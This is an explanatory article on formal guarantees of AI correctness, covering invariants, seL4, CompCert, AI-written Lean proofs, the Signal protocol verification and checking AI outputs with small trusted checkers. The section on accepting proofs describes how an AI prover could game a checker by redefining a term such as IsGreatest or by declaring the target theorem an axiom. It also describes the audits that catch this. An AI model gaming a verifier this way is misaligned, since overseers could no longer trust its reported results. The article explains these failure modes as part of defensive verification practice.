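# Formal guarantees of AI correctness: proof, argument and simulation

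## What a formal guarantee states and what it rests on

A formal guarantee of correctness states that a system will meet a precise requirement, and it is deduced from descriptions of the system and its surroundings. Engineers have obtained such guarantees for operating-system kernels, compilers, processors and train controls. Since machine-learned components began to steer cars and operate computers, researchers have asked whether similar guarantees are possible for artificial intelligence (AI). The techniques come from formal methods, a field that treats programs and machines as mathematical objects so that people can prove theorems about them.

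All these guarantees are conditional. If the description of the system and the assumptions about its environment are true, then the requirement holds in every case that the description allows. Deduction shows only that the requirement follows from these premises. Measurement, inspection and judgement are still needed to establish whether a real car or computer matches its description.

### Terms and tools

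A *specification* is a precise, machine-readable requirement, and *formal verification* is showing by deduction that a described system meets it. Writing a specification means choosing between meanings that ordinary language leaves ambiguous. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial on proving properties of vehicles and other computer-controlled machines, gives two ways to formalise the requirement that a car never travels backward: its velocity never falls below zero, or it never gets behind its starting point. A car that drives ten metres forward and then five metres back satisfies only the second.

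The standard notation for guarantees about programs goes back to C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. P is the *precondition*, and R describes the result, which later writers call the *postcondition*. His example program divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y, which is what division with remainder means.

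The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves, so that it always holds. The invariant is the equation x = r + y × q, and a step is one full pass through the loop. At the start, r is x and q is 0, so the equation is x = x + y × 0. One pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, and (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. For 17 divided by 5, the pairs (r, q) are (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and each satisfies 17 = r + 5 × q. The loop ends only when r is less than y, so the final values satisfy both x = r + y × q and r < y, for all values of x and y.

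Hoare points out that his notation covers only runs that finish, so the theorem does not guarantee that the program will finish. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever. The theorem is still true, because no run ends with a wrong answer, but the program never produces a quotient. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, warn more generally that a formal proof establishes exactly what was stated, which may not be what one meant or wanted.

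Hoare's proof for a two-line program took twelve lines, and he called the work excessively tedious. Software now does the tedious part. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, mechanically checks every step of proofs that people or other programs write in it. A small core, the *kernel*, does the checking, so a mistake elsewhere in the software cannot let a false theorem through. A *solver* automatically searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a property, an engineer asks the solver for values that violate it. If the solver establishes that there are none, the property holds. Both tools are used in *deductive verification*, which constructs a proof. *Model checking* instead searches every state that the described system can reach, which is feasible when the states are few enough or when the tool can treat large groups of them as one.

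A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if, given enough time, it certifies every true claim of its kind. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects every claim is sound and one that accepts every claim is complete, but neither verifier is useful. Soundness comes first where safety is at stake, because an unsound verifier lets bad designs through, while an incomplete one rejects some good designs.

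### A car in front of an obstacle

Invariants work for physical motion as well as for loops. For example, a car is moving at speed v toward a stationary obstacle at distance d, and brakes with constant deceleration b. The specification is that the car does not hit the obstacle, so d must never fall below zero.

This specification cannot serve as its own invariant. A car one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0 and will violate it within a tenth of a second. The invariant has to be a stronger condition which takes the speed into account:

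d ≥ v²/(2b)

The right-hand side is the stopping distance. Braking from v to a standstill takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, and their product is v²/(2b).

To show that braking preserves the condition, define the margin m = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after the car has stopped. While the car brakes, the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed shrinks at the rate b. In the notation of calculus, d′ = −v and v′ = −b. The margin therefore changes at the rate

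m′ = d′ − (2v × v′)/(2b) = −v + v = 0

So m does not change during braking. If m is zero or more when braking begins, it stays so until the car stops, and d also stays zero or more because v²/(2b) is never negative.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 8 m/s², the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. Suppose the driver brakes 30 metres from the obstacle, which leaves a margin of 5 metres. One second later the car has covered 16 metres and slowed to 12 m/s. It has 14 metres left and needs 144/16 = 9 to stop, so the margin is still 5 metres, and the car stops that far from the obstacle. If the driver had braked at 24 metres, the margin would have been −1 metre throughout, and the car would have reached the obstacle at 4 m/s.

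Quesel and colleagues use the same condition for a car approaching a stop sign, and they set out the general method of proof. One shows that the initial conditions imply the invariant, that one round of control and motion preserves it, and that the invariant implies the requirement. Together these steps prove that if the initial conditions hold, the requirement holds after every possible run. On its own, the equation v′ = −b would have the car roll backward after its speed reached zero. A real braking car stops, so Quesel and colleagues restrict the motion to speeds of zero or more. This restriction comes from their knowledge of how cars behave, not from logic.

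### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation above is as certain as arithmetic, but it does not show that this car brakes at 8 m/s² on this road. The engineer has assumed that figure, and has also assumed that the sensors report d and v correctly, the brakes act at once, and the obstacle stays still. If the road is wet, or the obstacle is a lorry reversing towards the car, the theorem remains true but the car may crash.

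The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. Careful projects publish theirs. For the seL4 kernel, *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works to its specification, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers regard the list as an achievement, with some reason, because someone who wants to trust the kernel has a few small pieces to inspect instead of many thousands of lines.

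The list of assumptions can also get shorter. The project's earlier paper, *seL4*, assumed a correct compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Later proofs about the translated code removed that assumption for the processor types they cover. But the developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people will have to check them by other means. For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory makes the proof's description of the machine false. The developers tell worried readers to focus on the assumptions, where they think an error is far more likely than in the proof checking.

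A safety proof for a car controlled by a neural network also rests on assumptions about traffic. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a car whose controller keeps within certain limits never collides with the car ahead or behind on a single straight lane, however long the trip. From the proof they derived conditions that a neural network must meet to serve as the controller. The theorem assumes that no car reverses or exceeds a top speed, that the brakes deliver at least a stated minimum, and that the controller reacts within a stated time. The theorem was not at fault, but the simulator supplied with the task did not match the task's written specification, and Prebet and colleagues found numerous situations in which networks trained in that simulator could act unsafely.

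### Proof and testing

The usual alternative to proof is testing. In 1969 Hoare described how a programmer runs a program on particular cases, changes it when a result is wrong, and after a reasonably wide variety of successes believes that it will always work. The programmer infers that belief from observed behaviour. Hoare instead started from the idea that one can in principle deduce all the properties of a program from its text alone. Correctness deduced this way is *intrinsic*, meaning that it follows from the system's own definition, which may be code or the weights of a neural network.

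The best-known statement of the difference comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014) repeat the line. The statement has exceptions. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points this out and adds that Dijkstra discussed such exceptions in the text where he made the statement.

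There are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values, so tests of a camera-based system can cover only a tiny fraction of the images it could receive. For automated driving, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) conclude that testing and simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all possible scenarios, and they use mathematical proof based on a model of the system instead.

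A proof covers every case of a model of the system, while a test runs the system itself in a few cases. Testing can therefore catch errors in the trusted base that further deduction from the same model would not find. A test drive, for example, exercises the tyres, brakes and sensors whose behaviour is only assumed in the braking proof, and one bad result can reveal that b was never 8. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had this in mind in 1977 when he warned users of a piece of his code that he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

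### Why learned systems are harder

Hoare's division program has a convenient invariant because a person designed the program and had a reason to think it would work. The invariant is a statement of that reason. A neural network gets its rule from training, which adjusts its weights, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs fit the data. Nobody wrote that rule, so it comes without a designer's argument that it will work.

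Suppose such a network replaces the braking rule and decides from v and d when to brake. Its weights define its behaviour completely, so deduction is still possible in principle. But the verifier has to prove that the network brakes whenever the margin is about to run out, across the whole range of speeds and distances. It has no explanation to follow, so it has to work through the network's arithmetic.

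The requirement is often vague as well. It is easy to write d ≥ 0 because distance is a number. A full specification of the component that finds the obstacle in a camera image would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. A requirement such as "give honest advice" is even harder to write as a formula. Even for an operating-system kernel, users may have expectations that the proved properties do not capture, as seL4's overview of its proofs acknowledges. For a system that people talk to in ordinary language, such expectations may be most of what they care about.

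A guarantee also rests on assumptions about the system's surroundings. Programs interact with a kernel through a fixed set of calls, but a car on a public road or an AI agent on the internet works in an *open environment*, one whose possible situations no one can list in advance. If the engineer assumes very little, for instance that other cars may do anything physically possible, almost no driving is provably safe, because another car could always swerve into the way. Stronger assumptions make a proof possible but are more likely to be false on a real road.

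These difficulties have divided researchers over what to prove. Some would leave the learned model unverified and prove that the ordinary software around it is correct, or have a simple, verified checker examine each of its outputs. Others want theorems about the network itself, or about a controller together with the machine it steers. The most ambitious proposals, called *guaranteed safe AI*, would certify an AI system relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Those who doubt that such proofs are feasible would rather measure failures in simulation and on the road and state a statistical bound, while safety engineers combine proofs, measurements and expert judgement in a structured argument called a *safety case*. The approach a person favours depends largely on their answers to three questions: what logic and limits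 on computation rule out, whether a specification can capture what people mean, and whether anyone can model an open environment accurately enough.

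## Proving that ordinary software meets its specification

Every neural network runs on conventional software. An operating system loads its weights, a compiler has translated the code that does the arithmetic, and if the network controls an agent on a computer, a sandbox limits which files and connections the agent can reach. People designed this software, so they can usually state what it should do and why it works. One group of researchers concludes that proof will bring the surest gains in the code that AI runs on and the code that AI writes.

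In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have an AI prove its program correct than have people review it. He thinks language models suit this work unusually well, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Until recently, cost limited full proofs to a few small, critical programs, and Kleppmann expects cheaper proofs to make more software worth verifying.

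### From a loop to a theorem

Deductive verification of a program goes through four steps: an engineer annotates the code, a tool generates proof obligations from the annotations, someone or something proves the obligations, and a checker confirms the result. The following program finds the largest of n numbers, a[0] to a[n−1]:

```
m = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
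```

The engineer first writes the precondition n ≥ 1, because an empty list has no largest number. The postcondition is that m is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it. The loop invariant is that i lies between 1 and n, and that m is one of the first i numbers and at least as large as each of them. To show that the loop ends, the engineer also gives a measure, which is a whole number that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Here the measure is n − i.

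From these annotations the tool produces formulas that no longer contain a loop:

- If n ≥ 1, the invariant holds when i = 1 and m = a[0].
- If the invariant holds and i < n, it still holds after one more pass.
- If the invariant holds and i ≥ n, the postcondition holds.
- Whenever the program reads a[i], the list has a number at that position.
- Each pass reduces n − i and leaves it at zero or more.

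The second formula takes the most work to prove and has two cases. If a[i] is larger than m, the program copies it into m, so the new m is larger than the old one and every earlier number. If a[i] is not larger, m stays the same and is at least as large as a[i] and every earlier number. In the third formula, i ≥ n and the invariant's i ≤ n together give i = n, so "the first i numbers" are the whole list.

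A solver can prove all five formulas without help. If the engineer forgets to put into the invariant that m is one of the numbers seen so far, however, the solver reports a counterexample to the third formula, in which the list is (1, 2), i is 2 and m is 100. The program never reaches that state, because m only takes values from the list. But the verifier has to check every state that the invariant allows, including this one now that the invariant is weaker.

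In a proof assistant, a person or an AI writes a proof of each formula and the kernel checks it. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, users rely on the solver's answer instead. Hoare's 1969 method did not prove that programs terminate. A modern verifier does this by checking that a measure decreases on each pass through a loop. The natural measure for Hoare's division program is the remainder r, which does not shrink when the divisor y is zero, so the verifier rejects the program until the engineer adds the precondition y > 0.

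The tool does the generating and much of the proving, but a person or a model has to supply the invariant. In an example from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a language model wrote an annotated selection sort, a program that repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into the next place, and Dafny rejected it. A second model, specialised in proofs, added one line, an invariant stating that every item already placed is no larger than any item still to be placed. Dafny then accepted the program. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes the need for such lines as a barrier to wider use, because most software developers have never learned the logic required to write them.

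### Two programs proved by hand

For about fifteen years, two systems served as the standard evidence that people can verify software of practical size. One is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Its developers specified what each kernel call should do and proved in Isabelle that the C code can do only what the specification permits. Their 2009 paper, *seL4*, reports 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The work took about 20 person-years (a person-year is one person's work for a year), with 11 spent on the proof itself and 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* wrongly says that the proof took twenty years.

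When the team used proof to compare the C code with a detailed design, they found 160 bugs. Testing and other analysis had found only 16 of them.

The other system is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote and verified in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler changes what the program does when translating it into machine instructions. Leroy and his colleagues proved that if the source program has a defined meaning and CompCert produces an output, the output behaves as the source prescribes. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), the first verified version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years of work over five calendar years.

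Tests of many compilers gave independent evidence of what this proof had achieved. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

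CompCert was among those compilers, and Csmith found bugs in it. Some were in the front end, which reads the source text and was unverified at the time. Others came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number that one instruction can hold. The proof was correct, but for a processor without that limit. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle of the compiler, which does the optimising, after about six years of processor time spent testing. They had found such errors in all the other compilers. This is strong evidence for the method. The errors they did find in CompCert were in the trusted base, so that is where to look for errors after verification.

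Proofs of this kind take a lot of work to maintain as well as to write. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted the maintenance problem in 1979, writing that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification." When the seL4 team added one feature, reply capabilities, re-verification took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The same essay cites a study of seL4 and other large Isabelle projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved.

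Proving software correct remained difficult even with automatic solvers. According to slides from Lean (2026), the widely used solver Z3 found thousands of defects at Microsoft, but proofs of whole programs were too brittle because small edits to the code made the solver fail. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine automation with human-written proofs.

### Machine-written proofs

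By late 2026 AI agents had reduced the labor that kept projects like seL4 and CompCert rare. In one of the clearest comparisons, *CompCert4Lean* describes how coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The corresponding part of the current compiler has 149,038 lines of Rocq in 154 modules, and the agents proved all 4,908 obligations for the path from C to the instructions of ordinary desktop processors. The agents had an easier task than Leroy because they had a finished proof to follow. But they also introduced a risk that Leroy did not face, since an agent could mistranslate a theorem and Lean would still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

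*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that verifies existing Rust cryptographic code without an earlier proof to copy. It is given the code, a contract for each function that outside programs can call, and a fixed library of mathematical facts that people have agreed to trust. It then works out specifications for the internal functions and proves that the code meets both these and the contracts. The paper reports 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees for a full verification. It covers two libraries in practical use, curve25519-dalek and the ChaCha20 cipher from RustCrypto, and leaves their executable code unchanged. The proofs apply only to the portable version of the code, not to the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

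Microsoft had begun similar work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library it uses in Windows and its cloud services. Microsoft Research (2025) explains the approach in *Rewriting SymCrypt in Rust to modernize Microsoft's cryptographic library*. Engineers rewrite an algorithm in Rust, whose compiler prevents many memory errors. A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust program into Lean, where the engineers prove that it computes what the published cryptographic standard prescribes. The proof does not cover how long the computation takes, and an attacker can sometimes infer a secret key from timing alone, so Microsoft uses a separate testing tool, Revizor, to look for timing leaks in the compiled code.

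All these projects needed someone to supply a specification. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem reported a way to obtain specifications in bulk. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, which run a function on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into theorems stating that the function does not fail on any input within stated limits. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. It wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and Rocq checked them.

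The attempts also exposed hundreds of errors that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that random testing is unlikely to cover. The theorems cover programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor in a modelled Linux environment. The property is also weak, since a function that never crashes may still return the wrong picture.

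With so much machine labour available, developers don't try to keep proofs short. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine instructions while they run. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, a ratio of 75 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because SafeJIT's proofs extend down to the machine code of two processor families. But it was 45 to 1 in the first version and rose as the developers added optimisations, so fast code is still harder to verify than simple code.

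### Signal's encryption

The most ambitious result so far is AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that Google DeepMind presented on 10 November 2026 and that its researchers had used to verify the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. The researchers worked on the compiled code of libsignal, the library in which Signal implements the protocol, for 64-bit Arm processors under Linux. Because the theorems are about the machine instructions, they hold even if the compiler made a mistake, so no verified compiler is needed. But a new release of the library or a change in the compiler's settings produces different instructions, and the proof then needs repair.

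The theorems cover not only the absence of crashes but also the confidentiality of messages, the authentication of senders, and the protection that remains after certain thefts of keys. One part of the protocol, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline and has only left some key material on a server. Another, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys, so that someone who steals a key cannot read earlier messages and loses access to new ones after further exchanges.

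According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and several AI models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini Carbon models wrote the proofs. Other agents then audited the result and marked about one per cent of the codebase for a person to look at again. The project took four weeks.

According to Tom's Hardware, the agents first defined in Lean what each processor instruction does, how memory and system calls work, and how a Linux process behaves. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines on the mathematics of the cryptographic protocol and about 5.3 million lines to show that the instructions in the compiled library carry it out.

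Lean checks those lines, so nobody has to read them. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the security properties and describe the machine. That is 0.4 per cent of the whole, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. An error there, such as an instruction whose description differs from what the chip does, would be the same kind of error as CompCert's PowerPC bugs.

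A specification can also be so weak that faulty code satisfies it. To test for this, the researchers took two bugs that Signal had fixed long before and put them back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents had stopped trying. Still, two bugs are a small sample, and experts already knew about both kinds.

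The theorems assume that the protocol's cryptographic primitives, basic operations such as ciphers and hash functions, are secure and correctly implemented. The proof represents each primitive by a contract that states what it does and what an attacker cannot do with it. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a mathematical advance that breaks a cipher or a programming error inside one. CryptoProver's theorems are about such components, and one could in principle combine them with the protocol's theorems if the contracts on both sides match. According to Libnanews, one assumption is also weaker than the protocol's "post-quantum" label suggests. PQXDH protects the secrecy of messages against future quantum computers, but its mutual authentication still relies on a conventional cryptographic problem that such computers might solve.

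The work did not cover the rest of the Signal app or other kinds of device. If someone added code to the app that copied each message before encryption, the theorems about libsignal would still be true. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined.

DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri call this the first formal verification of a widely deployed protocol's implementation by any method. Earlier work had covered parts of it. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, describes proofs about the core of Signal's newest key-changing code, which run automatically whenever an engineer edits that code. Cryspen thought at the time that verifying the full codebase was still some way off.

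The four weeks can't be counted as a saving over seL4's 20 person-years. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier proofs gave them a head start, and Google declined to disclose the cost, as Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports. Chaudhuri said that the method is far from scaling to all the world's software, and he does not want a process in which AI sets the goals and writes the proofs without human control. The researchers say that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," and that they spent more effort on specifications than on proofs.

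### How reliably the tools work

Large demonstrations show what a well-resourced team can do with a target it chose, while benchmarks give a better idea of how often a tool succeeds on tasks its makers did not select. Benchmark results vary widely.

*ProofCoder* (2026) reports tests on 200 lemmas from SV-COMP, a competition for program verifiers. Each lemma is a proof obligation from a real verification problem. Older systems proved between 12 and 36 per cent of them. AutoRocq, an AI agent for the Rocq proof assistant, proved 43 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Another agent, which builds its proofs one command at a time, proved 55.5 per cent with the same model, at a cost of about 50 cents per lemma. Obligations about loop invariants were the hardest. The second agent proved 48 per cent of these, compared with 73 per cent of the obligations to show that a calculation stays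 within the range of its number type.

Specialised systems have much higher reported scores on other sets of tasks. On Verina, a collection of short programming tasks in Lean, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* lists 100 per cent for the company's own system, Aleph, and 96.8 per cent for Harmonic's competing system, Aristotle. On 100 tasks from real-world software, it lists 94 per cent for Aleph and 69 per cent for Aristotle. These figures come from Aleph's vendor. The gap between Aristotle's two scores suggests that short exercises have become a poor guide to performance on practical code.

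Smaller models remain far behind. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), three specialised provers with 7 to 32 billion parameters proved only 14 to 16 per cent of 189 tasks within five attempts. The paper mainly examines whether proofs still hold after a programmer rewrites the code without changing what it does. Proofs from two of the models survived about 59 and 65 per cent of such changes, averaged over the tasks. On comparable tasks, the survival rates for all three provers were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than for the benchmark's reference proofs. The old objection that every edit ruins the proof is therefore somewhat weaker, and it is weaker still if an agent can write a new proof overnight.

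Statements of what the code should do are still in short supply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known logic errors in four widely used programs. In one method, the model attempted a correctness proof in prose, without a proof assistant, and looked for where the argument failed. It found 8 of the errors when it had only the source code and had to guess the rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

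When the same model did an ordinary code review, the figures were 11 and 20. Some of these errors were probably in the model's training data, since several recent models could recall most of those disclosed by 2024 without seeing the code. That would raise the scores in both conditions, so it does not explain the difference between them. The model was far better at reasoning from a requirement than at inferring one, even for conventional programs whose purpose is fairly clear.

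### The decisions of the model

Verified software can provide guarantees that hold whatever the AI does. The seL4 developers have also proved that, in a suitable configuration, one process cannot read or change another's memory without permission. The theorem holds regardless of which programs the processes run, so an operator can confine a neural network without understanding it or being able to predict its behaviour.

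But a useful model needs permissions, and the theorem does not cover how the model uses them. If an agent that may send email sends a patient's records to the wrong address, a verified kernel will pass the message on and a verified encryption library will encrypt it. Verifying the program that multiplies the weights would show that the computer applies the network exactly as its developers stored it, but a network that misjudges a tumour would still misjudge it. Similarly, when an AI writes a program and proves it correct, the theorem covers that program and not the AI's next answer, a limit that advocates of this approach accept.

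## Checking an AI's output instead of the AI

A proof about one program does not cover the AI's next answer, but developers can require a new proof with every output. They can make the AI as large and opaque as they like, because a small, simple program checks each proof and rejects any output whose proof fails.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro built a safety proposal on this idea in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. A valid proof is valid whoever found it, so in their view people could use the work of an AI that they neither understand nor trust. Greater intelligence would not help the AI cheat, because a false statement has no correct proof. They also wanted to build the check into hardware, so that a chip would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys stated rules. This would also block safe programs that nobody has managed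 to prove safe.

In Tegmark's group, people now write the specifications, coding agents write the proofs, and Lean checks them (Tegmark, 2026, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*). One example is a function from curve25519-dalek, the cryptographic library that CryptoProver also verified. The function stores a large number as five 64-bit numbers and reduces it modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Its programmers optimised it for speed, and it is hard to see from the code that it is correct. The theorem, which is much easier to read, is that for every input, the output equals the input modulo p, and both the output and each of its five parts stay below stated bounds.

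### Why checking is easier than finding

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by naming two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding them. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two numbers on paper in a few minutes, without knowing how Cole found them.

Formal proofs are also much harder to find than to check. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, so a checker can verify the steps one at a time, while a prover has to guess which step to try next. If a proof takes 30 steps and there are 10 plausible moves at each, the prover faces 10³⁰ possible sequences, while the checker examines 30 steps. A good prover, human or machine, narrows the search by ignoring unpromising moves. The checker doesn't need that skill, so it can be small enough for people to inspect.

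Finding proofs used to be the obstacle. In 2022, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* reported a new record for a neural prover, which solved 41.2 per cent of a collection of high-school competition problems. Lwin's *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported accepted proofs for all 672 problems in a benchmark drawn from the Putnam, a competition for university students, at an average cost of $4.72 each.

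Language models also write convincing arguments that are wrong. In the Leiden Declaration, summarised in Clubic's *Une preuve produite par l'IA est-elle vraiment fiable ?*, mathematicians from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere complain that automated techniques produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs. A referee has to read such an argument closely before rejecting it, but if it is written in Lean, the kernel rejects it at the first invalid step.

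### Proof-carrying code

The idea of attaching a proof to a product is older than language models. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted an operating system to run untrusted programs inside its kernel, where a faulty instruction can corrupt the whole machine. In their scheme, *proof-carrying code*, the system's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The program's supplier sends machine code together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the code itself what formula the proof must establish, then checks that it does.

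Because the receiver derives the formula, a stranger cannot send a harmful program with a proof about a harmless one. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula will usually change and the old proof will no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered code also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, short programs that select network messages. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and happened only once. The filter then ran at full speed without further safety checks.

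Their policy limited what a filter could do to memory but did not cover whether it selected the right messages. One policy could serve for every filter, but an AI that handles varied requests needs a new statement to be proved for each request, and much of the checking is then making sure that the proof is about that statement.

### How a proof becomes an accepted result

Before the AI does any work, someone writes the theorem in a trusted file and puts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics is written in this form, and its entry for the Riemann Hypothesis is the name of a proposition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, followed by `sorry`. The AI returns a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Lean's documentation for Comparator, a tool that compares the two files,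 treats the second as the work of someone trying to convince the reader.

The comparison must also cover the definitions the theorem depends on, because Lean can accept the second file even if a term in the theorem has changed its meaning. Lwin gives the example of Mathlib's term IsGreatest, which requires that a number belong to a set and that no member of the set be larger. An AI that redefines the term to require only membership can "prove" that 4 is the greatest of 3, 5 and 4 without changing the text of the theorem.

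People make this kind of mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a formalised equivalence with the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later a reader pointed to a line that labelled the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub (a stand-in for the real definition). In another discussion in the Lean community's archive, a reviewer found that a theorem named RH was trivial. It applied only to functions with a certain symmetry between s and 1 − s, which the zeta function lacks, since it is 0 at −2 but about 1.2 at 3.

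The next check lists every axiom, or statement that Lean accepts without proof, on which the finished theorem depends. Without this check, a prover could declare the desired theorem an axiom and then derive it in one line. Comparator's sample configuration permits only three axioms, all of which mathematicians use routinely. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second makes objects equal after a mathematician has grouped them as equivalent. The third, the axiom of choice, lets one pick an element from any non-empty collection. Lean also records `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so the check reveals a gap in any lemma on which the theorem depends.

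Lwin's results on software show that the meaning of "verified in Lean" depends heavily on this audit. The 100 tasks come from real-world software and are the same ones Aleph's vendor used. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, Lwin's system solved all 100 by the benchmark's own rules, but 88 under a policy that allows only the three standard axioms. The gap may not be the agents' fault, because existing lemmas in these projects can contain a `sorry` or rely on the output of compiled code that the kernel never checked. A separately written checker accepted 63 of the 69 proofs it judged.

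Lwin adds two precautions against the prover. A new AI session reviews each candidate without seeing how the first session arrived at it. The system also computes a digest of the file, a kind of fingerprint, so that nobody can swap the file between review and acceptance.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how far the number of primes differs from its expected value.

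On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a conventional paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news page. Alpöge had chosen the approach, but Claude supplied key steps from areas outside his expertise. He conceded that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Because he could not vouch for the whole argument, acceptance of the proof had to depend on the Lean check.

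Other people had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes their project, which developed the theory of the zeta function there and used the same definitions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes. That proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, because it would probably have failed if they were wrong.

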